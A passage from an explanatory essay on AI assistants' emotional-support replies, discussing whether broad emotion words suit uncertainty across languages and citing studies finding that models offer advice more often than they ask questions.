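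Emotion words also don't correspond exactly between languages, so an assistant that chose a narrow word by translating from English could be wrong where a broad word would not be. The Korean participants' complaints about GPT-4o show that generic wording can disappoint people in another language too. But Hong and colleagues didn't run the same conversations in English, so they can't say whether GPT-4o was vaguer in Korean. Researchers could run the paired test messages about the manager in several languages and have native speakers decide which words fit.

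An uncertain assistant has the best case for using a broad word when it also tries to find out more. The models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study rarely did so, although they were writing a single reply and couldn't hear an answer. Zhan and colleagues studied real conversations, where models could. Those models gave advice in 64 to 89 per cent of their replies and asked questions in 25 to 34 per cent, whereas people asked questions in 42 per cent of theirs. Caution may explain why an assistant tells the person who eats alone that their situation "sounds hard", but it doesn't explain why the assistant lists suggestions before asking what the evenings are like.
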